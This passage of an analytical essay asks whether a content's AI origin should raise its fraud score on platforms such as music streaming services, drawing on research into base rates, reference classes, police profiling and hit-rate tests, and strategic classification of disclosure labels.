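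AI origin may still carry some information when fraudsters succeed in making their bots look ordinary. If, to use invented figures again, 3% of ordinary-looking AI streams were fraudulent and 1% of other ordinary-looking streams were, the odds of fraud would be about three times as high for the AI streams. That could justify a small weight, though one far below 65. Smith spread his plays so thinly that the listening data for any one song was uninformative. Provenance would therefore have been more useful to a service that judged songs one at a time than to one that looked at his accounts together.

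Deezer could measure how much AI origin adds to the evidence of fraud by comparing fraud rates for AI tracks and other tracks with similar listening patterns, but it has only published rates for all AI streams together. To count fraudulent AI streams, it must already have a way to recognise fraud. If that method relies on listening patterns, Deezer could have caught most of the fraud in the 85% without its AI detector.

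### What is left at upload

If provenance has a distinct use in detecting music fraud, we should expect to find it with newly uploaded tracks, which have no listening pattern yet.

Even then, the service has some evidence to go on. *IncrementDET* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-generated music, screened its collection of supposedly human music for AI tracks. It used the tracks' release dates and templated titles, the accounts' registration dates, and their other uploads to identify a group of accounts whose tracks were probably AI-generated. The study was looking for AI music, not fraud, but spam filters also look for bulk uploads and near-duplicates. A service that already uses such signals may therefore learn less from an AI detector than it expects.

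The strongest case for using provenance is therefore a new account that uploads one track with an unremarkable title. The service knows almost nothing specific about this uploader, but it has to assign some probability of fraud. Treating the track like any other upload is also a choice of prior, and a less accurate one if AI tracks from new accounts are fraudulent more often. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) state in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that the less accurate we expect the specific evidence to be, the closer a prediction should stay to the prior. The specific evidence is weakest at upload, so the prior should matter most then. Acting at upload can also stop a fraud before it costs anyone money.

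This is a good argument for having a prior, but the prior may not be very different for AI tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that in June 2026, at the peak, more than half of new uploads were AI-generated. Bayes' rule puts a limit on how much a trait that common can raise the probability of fraud:

fraud rate among AI uploads = fraud rate among all uploads × (AI share of fraudulent uploads ÷ AI share of all uploads)

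Learning that an upload is AI-generated multiplies the probability of fraud by the AI share of fraudulent uploads divided by the AI share of all uploads. The AI share of fraudulent uploads cannot exceed 100%, so if 50% of all uploads are AI-generated, the probability can at most double. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of all uploads were fraudulent. Even if all of those were AI-generated, 90% of AI-generated uploads would be legitimate. Fraudulent uploads would be only about 2.1 times as likely as legitimate ones to be AI-generated (the likelihood ratio).

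The limit has also been falling quickly. The Next Web reports that AI tracks made up roughly 10% of Deezer's daily uploads in January 2025, when AI origin could in principle have raised the probability of fraud at most tenfold. By that April the share was 18%, which lowered the maximum to between five and six times. Human-made uploads could still be much safer than AI ones, and in the extreme case would contain no fraud at all. But selecting half of all uploads doesn't give a service a small, high-risk group of new tracks.

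A prior set at upload also matters more the longer the service must rely on it. A song earns no royalties until somebody plays it, and every play gives the service more evidence. The service can accept a doubtful track, watch who listens, and withhold the royalties if the listeners turn out to be bots. Deezer's policy since July 2026 mostly works this way. Deezer does not reject AI tracks at upload, but it removes those that people have used for streaming fraud and those that nobody has streamed for at least six months.

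An email filter has much less time. It has to decide before the recipient reacts, because a scam can do its damage the first time someone reads it. If AI writing is more common in scams than in honest email from similar senders, the case for a prior is stronger for email than for music. The available data support that premise better for spam than for requests for wire transfers, which are more dangerous.

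### Base-rate neglect

The idea that people give too little weight to priors comes largely from Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. In the best known, they told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

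Bayes' rule predicts how much the two groups' estimates should differ, even if nobody knows how informative a description is. The prior odds of an engineer are 70 to 30 in one group and 30 to 70 in the other. Both groups read the same description, so they should multiply these odds by the same likelihood ratio, and the final odds should be 5.44 times as high in the 70-engineer group. If the 30-engineer group gave a description a 50% chance of belonging to an engineer, the 70-engineer group should have given it about 84%. Their average estimates were 50% and 55%, respectively.

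One description was of Dick, a married 30-year-old of high ability whom his colleagues liked. Kahneman and Tversky wrote it to contain no clue about his profession, so the correct answers were 30% for one group and 70% for the other. The median estimate was 50% in both. Participants gave exactly the correct answers when they had no description, so they knew how to use the prior but dropped it when they were given worthless evidence.

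Both sides of the argument over AI provenance can appeal to this result. If a fifth of new AI uploads were fraudulent, a reviewer who ignored that because the artist's biography sounded sincere would be making the same mistake as the participants who read about Dick. A reviewer would also make it by seeing an "AI-generated" flag, thinking of a typical fraudster, and forgetting that very few uploads of any kind are fraudulent. We can start with the fraud rate for all streams and treat AI origin as evidence, or start with the fraud rate for AI streams. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, and with Deezer's figures both give 85%. Starting at 85% and then multiplying the odds by 65 is an error because it counts AI origin twice, which raises the result to over 99%.

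Later researchers disputed how general base-rate neglect is. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) retested the engineer and lawyer problem to see whether people's use of base rates depends on how they picture the task. They pointed out that the problem calls for revising probabilities only if the descriptions are drawn at random. The same condition matters for fraud teams, whose cases are rarely a random sample of uploads. If other signals have already selected the accounts that reach a reviewer, the fraud rate among all uploads is the wrong prior for those accounts.

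*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) went further and argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. On Koehler's reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the other evidence. He also objected to applying Bayes' rule mechanically without checking its assumptions, because real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. People can sometimes ignore base rates without judging less accurately, he noted, for instance when other information makes the base rates redundant.

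A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), called Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended Bayes' rule as a standard for judgement. Some later evidence supports Koehler's account of what people do. The Psychonomic Society's *Bayes battling baserate neglect in medical diagnosis* describes a study by Rottman and colleagues in which medical residents diagnosed patients from short written cases. Residents who believed a disease was more common also thought it a more likely diagnosis, so they were not ignoring base rates.

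Koehler's point about unstable base rates probably matters more for a misuse classifier than the dispute over human psychology, because software can easily multiply odds. Deezer's reported fraud rate for AI streams rose from up to 70% to up to 85% within a few months, enough to more than double the likelihood ratio. A weight chosen in September 2025 and never updated would soon have been badly out of date.

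### Which group should the prior come from?

Every uploader belongs to many groups, which can have different fraud rates. For example, a musician with a twelve-year-old account might use a small distributor and have recently started releasing AI tracks. Suppose fraudsters make up 5% of people who upload AI music, 0.5% of people with accounts more than ten years old, and 12% of that distributor's customers. Nobody else belongs to all three groups, so the service has no fraud rate for people exactly like this musician. Its prior could be 5%, 0.5% or 12%, depending on which group it picks.

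Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The members of a narrower group are more like the person in question, but there are fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. Roth and Tolbert point out that a group limited to people identical in every way would be empty. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major account of what probability is, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) similarly argues that a doctor who calls a probability a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

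One response is to accept that there may be no single right number. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised Koehler for giving too little attention to the difference between being permitted and being required to adopt a base rate as one's probability. He also raised the possibility that a probability judgement can be indeterminate. In the musician's case, the evidence may support nothing more exact than a range from 0.5% to 12%.

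Another response is to use data to choose the reference class. A University of Kent blog post discusses Edward Cheng's proposal, made for legal cases, to compare reference classes with the tools statisticians use to compare models. The main tool is the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that fit the data and penalises complexity. It would support treating AI uploaders as a separate group only if that improved predictions enough to justify the added complexity.

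Roth and Tolbert's own answer applies to systems that make thousands of predictions, as a misuse classifier does. Suppose a platform has two fraud models, only one of which uses AI provenance, and both seem equally accurate overall. The platform finds the accounts on which the models disagree substantially and splits them by which model gives the higher score. In each group, the models predict different average fraud rates, so at least one must be wrong. The platform checks the actual rate, corrects whichever model was further off, and repeats this until the models nearly agree.

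Suppose that for 2,000 accounts, the model with provenance predicts an average fraud rate of 20% and the model without it predicts 8%. Investigators then check a random sample of these accounts. If 9% are fraudulent, the first model gives provenance too much weight on these accounts. If 19% are, the second model is missing a real signal of fraud. Roth and Tolbert prove that every correction makes the corrected model more accurate and that the process ends after a limited number of rounds. They roughly estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two reasonably good models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. A large streaming service receives more tracks than that in a day, but it would have to find out which sampled cases were fraudulent, and it could not sample only from accounts it had already flagged.

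This would show a platform how many points to assign to AI provenance across all its accounts, which is what a classifier's designer needs to know. It would not determine the correct probability for the musician with the twelve-year-old account, because two models can give the same probabilities for almost every account and still give different ones for one unusual person.

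## Does checking AI-generated content first catch more fraud?

Suppose a platform knows that people who upload AI content commit fraud more often than its other users. Its reviewers can examine only some accounts, so the obvious policy is to start with the AI uploaders. This is a form of profiling, which means choosing whom to check or penalise by a group trait correlated with wrongdoing. Economists have mostly studied profiling by the police, where the trait is usually race. The same arithmetic applies to AI use, although race and the use of a tool differ morally in many ways.

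A hypothetical platform has 5,000 uploaders. Of the 1,000 who use AI, 100 commit fraud, and of the 4,000 others, 200 do. Reviewers can check 500 accounts and always recognise fraud. If they review 10% of each group, they catch 10 fraudsters among the AI uploaders and 20 among the others, for a total of 30. If they instead review 30% of the AI uploaders and 5% of the others, the same 500 reviews catch 30 and 10, for a total of 40. The hit rate, or the share of checked accounts that are fraudulent, rises from 6% to 8%. As long as nobody changes their behaviour, the platform would catch the most fraudsters, 50, by using all 500 reviews on AI uploaders.

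The gain is smaller when AI content is common. On Deezer, where about half of new uploads are AI-generated, reviewing only those could catch at most twice as much fraud as random checks. Ranking people by their individual risk can do much better than sorting them by one trait. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses police officers who frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. They could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks if they had searched only people likely to be armed.

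### The hit-rate test

The calculation above assumes that fraudsters do not react to being checked more often. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, built a model in which they do. A motorist who carries drugs gains *u* if the police do not search the car and loses *j* if they do. If the police search motorists of this type with probability *γ*, the expected payoff from carrying drugs is:

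(1 − *γ*) × *u* − *γ* × *j*

This is positive only when *γ* is below *u* ÷ (*u* + *j*), so enough searches will deter the motorist. Police officers want to find drugs, but each search has a cost, so they search a group only if its members carry drugs often enough to justify that cost.

If one group carries drugs more often, officers search it more, and its members respond by carrying less. This continues until the hit rate, the share of searches that find drugs, is the same for both groups, though police may still search one group far more often. If one group's hit rate is lower, officers must be willing to search its members on weaker grounds, which counts as prejudice in the model. Equal hit rates are consistent with statistical discrimination, which means treating individuals differently because of accurate or supposed averages for their group.

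Knowles and colleagues tested this on searches along Interstate 95 in Maryland. Between January 1995 and September 1996, 80% of the motorists whom state police searched there were Black, compared with 18% of motorists on the road. A 1999 version of their paper covers 1,582 searches up to January 1999. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black motorists and 32% of searches of white motorists, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The economists concluded that the police could have been maximising drug finds without any prejudice against Black motorists. Police found drugs in only 11% of searches of Hispanic motorists, which suggests prejudice in their model, though there were just 97 such searches.

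Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union had already used similar figures to argue the opposite. In a court memorandum quoted by Knowles and colleagues, they reported hit rates of 28.4% for Black motorists and 28.8% for white motorists, and argued that the racial disparity in searches was therefore unnecessary. The lawyers were right if Black and white motorists carry drugs equally often regardless of how often police search them, but not if the rates are equal only because the extra searches deterred Black motorists, in which case the economists were right. The hit rates would be the same either way, so to find out which explanation is true, someone would have to change the search rates and see what motorists did.

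A platform could misread its own data in the same way. If reviewers find fraud equally often among people who upload AI-generated content and people who don't, knowing that content is AI-generated may not help predict fraud, or the extra reviews may be reducing fraud among those who upload it.

The model also assumes that motorists know how likely the police are to search them, which critics have called a strong assumption. It is a strong one for platforms too, since they don't publish their review rates, but a fraudster with hundreds of accounts can estimate the rate from how many the platform bans. A second problem is that the police never encounter many offenders. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, Dharmapala generalised the model to allow for this and found that the Maryland data were as consistent with prejudice against Black men as with no prejudice.

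### The next review matters more than the average one

Even if nobody changes their behaviour, average hit rates can mislead a platform about which accounts to review next. Suppose it reviews the 100 most suspicious AI accounts and finds 60 fraudulent, then reviews the 100 most suspicious other accounts and finds 30. Although the AI accounts have the higher hit rate, the next review may be more likely to find fraud in the other group. Perhaps the 60 fraudulent AI accounts belonged to one conspicuous bot farm at the top of the ranking, and the next 40 accounts were all honest. The next AI account is then almost certainly honest too. If the 30 fraudulent accounts in the other group were spread evenly through the ranking, the next account there has perhaps a 30% chance of being fraudulent.

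Economists call this problem infra-marginality, because the average includes clear cases as well as those at the margin, where the decision is close. The legal scholar Ian Ayres first discussed it in detail in 2002. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search every driver whose chance is above 10% will have hit rates of 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The hit-rate test would indicate prejudice against Black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to everyone.

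Simoiu and colleagues then examined 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Since they could not observe how suspicious each driver looked to the officer, they fitted a model that estimates, for each race and department, how the chance of carrying contraband varies among drivers and how high it must be before an officer searches. The model estimated that, statewide, officers required a 15% chance of contraband to search a white driver but only 7% to search a Black driver, even though they found contraband at similar rates in those searches (32% for white drivers and 29% for Black drivers).

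Police in Raleigh found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers, so searching more Black drivers would seem likely to turn up more. But the model's thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. If those thresholds are right, the least promising searches of Black drivers found contraband less often than the least promising searches of white drivers, and police would have found more by moving some searches to white drivers. The researchers admit that it is hard to know for sure which test describes Raleigh better, though they give several reasons to trust theirs.

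Unlike researchers who study the police, platforms have a record of the score that led to each review. They can therefore compare the lowest-scoring accounts they reviewed in two groups, those with AI-generated content and those without. If 8% of these accounts are fraudulent in the AI group and 3% in the other group, moving some reviews to the AI group will catch more fraud, at least until fraudsters respond.

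It can also compare reviewers who check different numbers of accounts. *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2020) makes this comparison for highway troopers in Texas. Troopers who searched more motorists found contraband in about the same share of searches as those who searched fewer, so the additional searches were no less productive. The paper concludes that troopers could search all races at equal rates without finding less contraband, assuming motorists behaved as before. So giving up extra checks on people with a trait does not always reduce the number of catches, even when the trait is correlated with wrongdoing.

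### Catching more fraud and having less of it

A platform presumably wants less fraud, and catching more fraudsters is only one way to get it. Bernard Harcourt, a legal scholar, objects to police profiling on these grounds in *Against Prediction* (2007). In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (2006), he accepts that profiling a group that offends more will catch more offenders at first. But if the total number of checks is fixed, more checks on one group mean fewer on everyone else, who may respond by offending more. For example, US tax authorities targeted drywall contractors and car dealers for audits in the mid-1990s. Harcourt would expect those groups to cheat less, but accountants and bankers to cheat a little more once they realise they are less likely to be audited.

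Harcourt uses the economic term "elasticity" to mean how strongly a group's offending responds to policing. If the profiled group responds less than everyone else, profiling can increase total crime.

Suppose that after the invented platform starts reviewing 30% of AI uploaders and 5% of the others, the number of fraudsters falls from 100 to 90 among the AI uploaders and rises from 200 to 220 among the others. Reviewers would then catch 27 of the 90 and 11 of the 220.

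| | 10% of each group reviewed | AI uploaders reviewed first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of AI uploaders | 100 | 300 |
| Reviews of others | 400 | 200 |
| Fraudsters among AI uploaders | 100 | 90 |
| Fraudsters among others | 200 | 220 |
| Fraudsters caught | 30 | 38 |
| Total fraudsters | 300 | 310 |
| Fraudsters not caught | 270 | 272 |

After the platform moves 200 reviews from other uploaders to AI uploaders, the fraud team catches 27% more fraudsters with the same staff. But the platform also has 10 more fraudsters than before, because those reviews prevent 10 frauds among AI uploaders and had been preventing 20 among the others. Slightly more fraudsters also escape.

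Suppose the policy had deterred many more people, so that only 50 AI uploaders still committed fraud. There would be 270 fraudsters instead of 300, but reviewers would catch only 26, four fewer than under equal review rates. A team that judged itself by the number of catches would abandon this policy and keep the one that increased fraud.

*Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles, 2005) explains why hit rates are a poor guide to deterrence. In their model, each person offends if the gain is worth the risk of being caught, and some people gain more than others. The hit rate depends on how many people in a group still offend, while the effect of one more search depends on how many are close to stopping. One group could contain many offenders whom nothing will deter, and another could contain few offenders, most of them close to stopping. To minimise crime, the police should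 therefore divide searches so that one more search would prevent the same amount of crime in either group, even if the hit rates differ.

Dominitz and Knowles note that maximising arrests can even maximise crime, drawing on earlier work by Persico, one of the economists behind the Maryland study. *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (Persico, 2002) sets out the conditions under which making the police treat two groups more equally reduces total crime. These conditions depend on how legal earning opportunities are distributed within each group.

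### Is Harcourt right about platforms?

In the main economic reply to Harcourt, *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, Margalioth (2008) argues that profiling is always efficient if the police do it properly. This conflicts with Harcourt's argument less than it seems to. Knowing which group someone belongs to can't make the best available policy worse, because the police could always ignore it. In the example, a platform that knew how each group would respond could also use AI provenance to review the other uploaders more, which would still be a case against checking AI content first.

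Other readers doubted that offenders calculate so carefully. Peter Moskos, who reviewed the book, found the argument intriguing "more as theory than as practice". Harcourt answers this kind of objection in a 2011 blog post, *Minority Report Leon Neyfakh on Risk*, arguing that even if people do not respond to punishment, profiling still does disproportionate damage to the jobs and families of the profiled group. This is a good reason to worry when the punishment is prison, but a weaker one when a platform mostly bans accounts and withholds royalties. If fraudsters ignore the review rate, the invented platform catches 40 of them instead of 30, and fraud does not increase.

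Neither side had the data to settle the matter. *Against Prediction* acknowledges that police search records do not measure how often groups offend or how they respond to policing. *Harcourt contra divinationem* (Shalizi, 2007), a favourable review of the book, concludes that we have no reason to think profiling helps in any controversial case. This seems too strong for platforms, where we know something about how the fraud works.

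Michael Smith relied on AI music to hide his streaming bots, which suggests that streaming fraudsters might respond strongly to checks on AI music. Closer checks on AI catalogues would have made his fraud harder, and honest musicians would probably not have started using bots just because reviewers were checking their music less. If so, checking AI music first could reduce fraud as well as catch more of it.

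But deterring someone from one kind of fraud can push them into another. Harcourt cites research on the metal detectors that US airports installed in 1973. Hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The detectors screened everyone, so this is evidence about substitution rather than profiling. Streaming fraudsters could similarly switch from AI-generated recordings to human-made ones. If 10 of them did, the platform would have deterred none of them and would review them less often than before.

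AI provenance is also easier to change or hide than race. Persico and Todd's *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* extends the hit-rate model to traits that drivers can alter to avoid attention. On a platform, fraudsters can remove metadata or deny using AI, and honest users may hide their AI use too. Some fraudsters will then no longer be in the group that the platform checks more often.

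### Press's square-root rule

Profiling can also waste checks by sending reviewers back to people whom they have already cleared. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied a checkpoint that is looking for one wrongdoer in a population of *N* people. Each person *j* has a known prior probability *p* of being the wrongdoer. At every check, the checkpoint selects person *j* with probability *q*, and it keeps no record of earlier checks. If *j* is the wrongdoer, finding them takes 1 ÷ *q* checks on average. So, before anyone knows who the wrongdoer is:

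expected number of checks = sum of (*p* ÷ *q*) over all *N* people

If the checkpoint selects people in proportion to their priors, *q* equals *p* for everyone. Each term in the sum is then 1, and the total is *N*. If it selects people uniformly at random, *q* is 1 ÷ *N* for everyone, and the total is again *N*. Profiling in proportion to risk is therefore no faster than random checks. It finds high-risk wrongdoers sooner but low-risk ones later, and the two effects cancel out.

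Press proves that the fastest method is to make *q* proportional to the square root of *p*. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* illustrates the rule with someone who is nine times as likely as others to be a terrorist. The checkpoint should select that person three times as often, because three is the square root of nine.

Suppose one fraudster is hiding among 100 people who upload AI-generated content and 900 who don't. If each person in the first group is nine times as likely to be the fraudster as each person in the second, the fraudster is equally likely to be in either group.

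| Method | Share of checks on AI uploaders | Average checks to find the fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with repeats | 10% | 1,000 |
| In proportion to the prior, with repeats | 50% | 1,000 |
| Square root of the prior, with repeats | 25% | 800 |
| Each account once, AI uploaders first | depends on when the search ends | about 300 |

The last row matters most for platforms. A reviewer with a list can check every AI uploader once, then move on to the others. Press calls this the authoritarian strategy because it requires a state that can list its whole population and screen people in order. Airport screeners can check only the people who turn up, but a platform already has a list of its accounts and usually records which ones it has reviewed. Scientific American's conclusion that profiling is no better than random checks doesn't apply to a platform that works through such a list.

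The square-root rule becomes more relevant when a past review is a poor guide to the present. Someone who used an account honestly in March may start using bots in June or sell the account to a criminal, and a banned fraudster may return under a new name. Reviewers can also miss fraud. Press extends the model to checks that detect the wrongdoer only some of the time, and finds that the square-root rule then comes closer to the best possible method, because even an ordered search has to repeat checks. The rule also assigns more checks to people whose wrongdoing is harder to detect. If reviewers are only a quarter as likely to recognise fraud in one account as in another with the same prior probability of fraud, the rule has them check the first account twice as often.

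If accounts that upload AI-generated content have a higher fraud rate, a platform that repeatedly samples accounts for review should therefore check them more often than others, but the increase in checks should be proportionally smaller than the difference in fraud rates. This holds only if the platform's initial estimates of fraud risk are accurate and fraudsters don't change their behavior in response to the checks, because Press's model leaves out deterrence.

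### The cost to honest uploaders

Each policy also flags some honest people for review. When the invented platform reviews 10% of each group, it flags 470 honest uploaders, 90 of whom use AI. When it reviews AI uploaders first, it flags slightly fewer honest uploaders, 462, but 273 of them use AI. An honest AI user's chance of being reviewed rises from 10% to 30%, while other honest uploaders' chance halves.

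Flagging honest uploaders may not matter much if a review takes a few minutes and they never notice it. It matters a great deal if the platform skips the review and penalises everyone it flags, because it would then punish 273 honest AI uploaders to stop 27 fraudsters. That would be worthwhile only if the harm to an honest uploader were less than about a tenth of the benefit of stopping a fraudster. The jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted would require a probability of fraud above about 91% before penalising anyone.

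Weighing harms against benefits in this way may not be enough. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* discusses an argument by Cheng, the legal scholar who proposed using statistical tools to choose reference classes, that a justice system should also keep the probability of a false conviction acceptably low, regardless of the total benefit. A platform could similarly cap the share of honest AI-content uploaders it penalises, even if a higher share would stop more fraud.

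Human review reduces these mistakes but does not eliminate them, and the mix of cases can affect reviewers' accuracy. In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs for fakes, participants made more mistakes on whichever kind of ID was rarer, whether only 20% were fake or only 20% were genuine. If fraud reviewers are similar, a classifier that fills their queue mostly with fraudsters may make them more likely to misjudge the few honest people in it.

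### What a platform could measure

The most important unknown is how much fraud one more review prevents in each group. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) estimated something similar in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, using Belgian police data on traffic to estimate how much speeding additional enforcement deters. They also showed that it can be efficient for police to alternate between ordinary enforcement and short periods of intense surveillance.

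A platform could run a cleaner experiment because it controls its own review rates. For example, it could randomly split its music distributors into two groups, review AI uploaders and other uploaders at equal rates in one group, review AI uploaders first in the other, and continue long enough for fraudsters to notice. It would then need to measure all the fraud in each group, including fraud that its ordinary reviews miss, by auditing a separate random sample of accounts, whatever their scores. Counting catches isn't enough because the count depends on where reviewers looked, and a classifier trained on those catches can inherit the same bias.

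The experiment should also measure fraud by the amount of money involved, as well as by the number of accounts. A policy that stopped one operation as large as Smith's could be worth more than one that caught hundreds of small fraudsters. And the experiment should check whether fraudsters who leave the AI group move elsewhere, for instance by looking for bots that have switched from AI tracks to other music. If fraudsters move between the two sets of distributors during the experiment, the comparison will exaggerate the difference between the policies.

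The platform would need to audit about 13,500 AI uploaders under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their fraud rate from 10% to 9%. Detecting the rise in total fraud from 300 to 310 would take more than 200,000 audits under each policy, because the overall rate rises only from 6% to 6.2%. The rise in catches from 30 to 38, however, would appear in the fraud team's ordinary reports.

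## What happens to honest labelling when a label brings suspicion?

A platform that wants to check AI content first has to find it, and the easiest way is to ask uploaders to label it. Uploaders choose whether to label their work, but an AI detector can flag it even if they don't. Honest people probably label more often than fraudsters do, so labelled content and detected content come from different mixes of honest people and fraudsters, even when the label and the detector both correctly identify AI content.

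### Labelled content and detected content

In an invented example, a platform has 9,000 honest creators who do not use AI, 1,000 honest creators who do, and 300 fraudsters, all of whom use AI. Fraudsters make up 2.9% of all creators (300 of 10,300). A perfect AI detector would flag the 1,300 creators who use AI, 23% of whom are fraudsters.

Suppose that 80% of the honest AI users label their work, but only 5% of the fraudsters do. The labelled group then contains 800 honest creators and 15 fraudsters, so its fraud rate is 1.8%, below the rate for the whole platform. A misuse classifier that learned the 23% figure from detected content and applied it to labelled content would overstate the risk about twelvefold.

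All of the fraudsters use AI, compared with a tenth of the honest creators, so AI origin has a likelihood ratio of 10 and is evidence of fraud. But 5% of fraudsters label their work, compared with 8% of all honest creators, so a label has a ratio of about 0.6 and is weak evidence of honesty.

Suppose creators then hear that labelled work attracts fraud checks, and the share of honest AI users who label their work falls to 20%. The labelled group now contains 200 honest creators and the same 15 fraudsters, so its fraud rate is 7%. The label has become a sign of higher fraud risk, even though the fraudsters are behaving as before and the platform has no more fraud.

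| Honest AI users who label | Fraud rate, labelled creators | Likelihood ratio of a label | Fraud rate, AI users who do not label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 0.6 | 59% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 1 | 36% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 2.5 | 26% |

The last column matters to a platform that has both labels and a good detector. When most honest AI users label their work, someone who hides their AI use is more likely than not to be a fraudster, but when few do, honest people who hide it outnumber the fraudsters by almost three to one. So if suspicion discourages honest labelling, it also makes concealment weaker evidence of fraud.

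### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of how people change their behaviour or data to get a better result when they know how a classifier will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a "Jury", who publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant", who can pay to alter an input before the Jury classifies it. In the paper's example, a school learns that students do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses this in admissions, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody will read.

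In the game, the Contestant gets 1 for being accepted and −1 for being rejected, so it will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever doing so costs less than 2. The Jury should anticipate this when designing the classifier. For example, if parents would buy up to 50 extra books to get their child accepted, the school could require 50 more books than it otherwise would.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each part of a message. For example, removing a link to malware is expensive because the link is the purpose of the message. Their classifier did better than a standard one even with only a little gaming and somewhat inaccurate cost estimates.

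Unlike the malware link, an AI label is very easy to leave out. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) covers cases like this, in which people can hide facts about themselves but can't invent them. It calls a classifier truthful if hiding something never gets anyone a better result, and shows that a designer who considers only truthful classifiers won't miss a better one. If everyone hides whatever counts against them, the classifier will make the same decisions as one that never counted it.

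By this reasoning, adding points to a fraud score for an AI label gains nothing once people have adapted. But some people would keep labelling because they are honest or because the rules require it, and the points would fall mostly on them.

The platform could instead treat a label as a sign of honesty, since only 1.8% of labelled creators in the example are fraudsters. This would work until the fraudsters noticed and started labelling their work too. If they did so as often as honest AI users, the fraud rate among labelled creators would rise to 23%, the same as for AI users in general.

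In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), Milli and colleagues define "social burden" as the average minimum cost to people who deserve a positive decision of getting one. They find a trade-off between this burden and the accuracy of a classifier that accounts for gaming. For example, if a school that selects students by how many books their parents own starts requiring 50 more to offset gaming, a good student whose parents own few has to buy them too.

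The social burden measure doesn't fit AI labels well. The easiest way for an honest AI user to avoid suspicion is to leave out the label. That takes no effort, so the measured burden would be close to zero. But where a platform requires disclosure, leaving out the label breaks its rules. Someone who refuses to break them has to accept the extra checks or stop using AI, and the measure doesn't account for this.

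### Do people trust creators less for disclosing AI use?

Creators who disclose using AI already lose trust, and fraud checks would add a second disadvantage. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested whether disclosing AI use reduces trust, in tasks ranging from analytics to art. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it.

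Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. Schilke and Reimann also found a penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

A creator who expects to be caught does better to disclose, but one who thinks detection is unlikely may not. If, to use invented figures, disclosure reduces an audience's trust by 18% and exposure reduces it by 30%, staying silent preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 60%. Extra fraud checks on labelled work would make silence attractive even at higher chances of exposure.

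People can penalise work labelled as AI-made even when they find nothing wrong with the work itself. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which 565 participants rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labelled as AI-made. In a study by Rae, which *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises, participants trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought the writers of labelled texts were less qualified and had made less effort.

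These experiments mostly measure opinions, which may not translate into lost income. *How to Disclose?* (2026) finds that disclosing AI use hurt the performance of real projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers then designed four experiments to test two possible reasons: backers might think the creator less competent, or they might suspect "AI washing", which usually means exaggerating AI's role to make a product sound impressive. That suspicion is more plausible for a new gadget than for a song.

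Other results suggest that disclosure can be harmless. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that not every disclosure lowered trust. LeeYouk (2026) reports in *Unspectacular Feed* that the detailed disclosures in this study reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants said they preferred more detail. A study of this size could easily have missed a small effect from the one-line disclosure.

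LeeYouk also cites research in which AI labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with social media posts. In another study, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. So the penalty seems to depend on the audience and the reason for using AI. A platform that adds the same number of points for every AI label would ignore these differences.

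### Would creators stop labelling?

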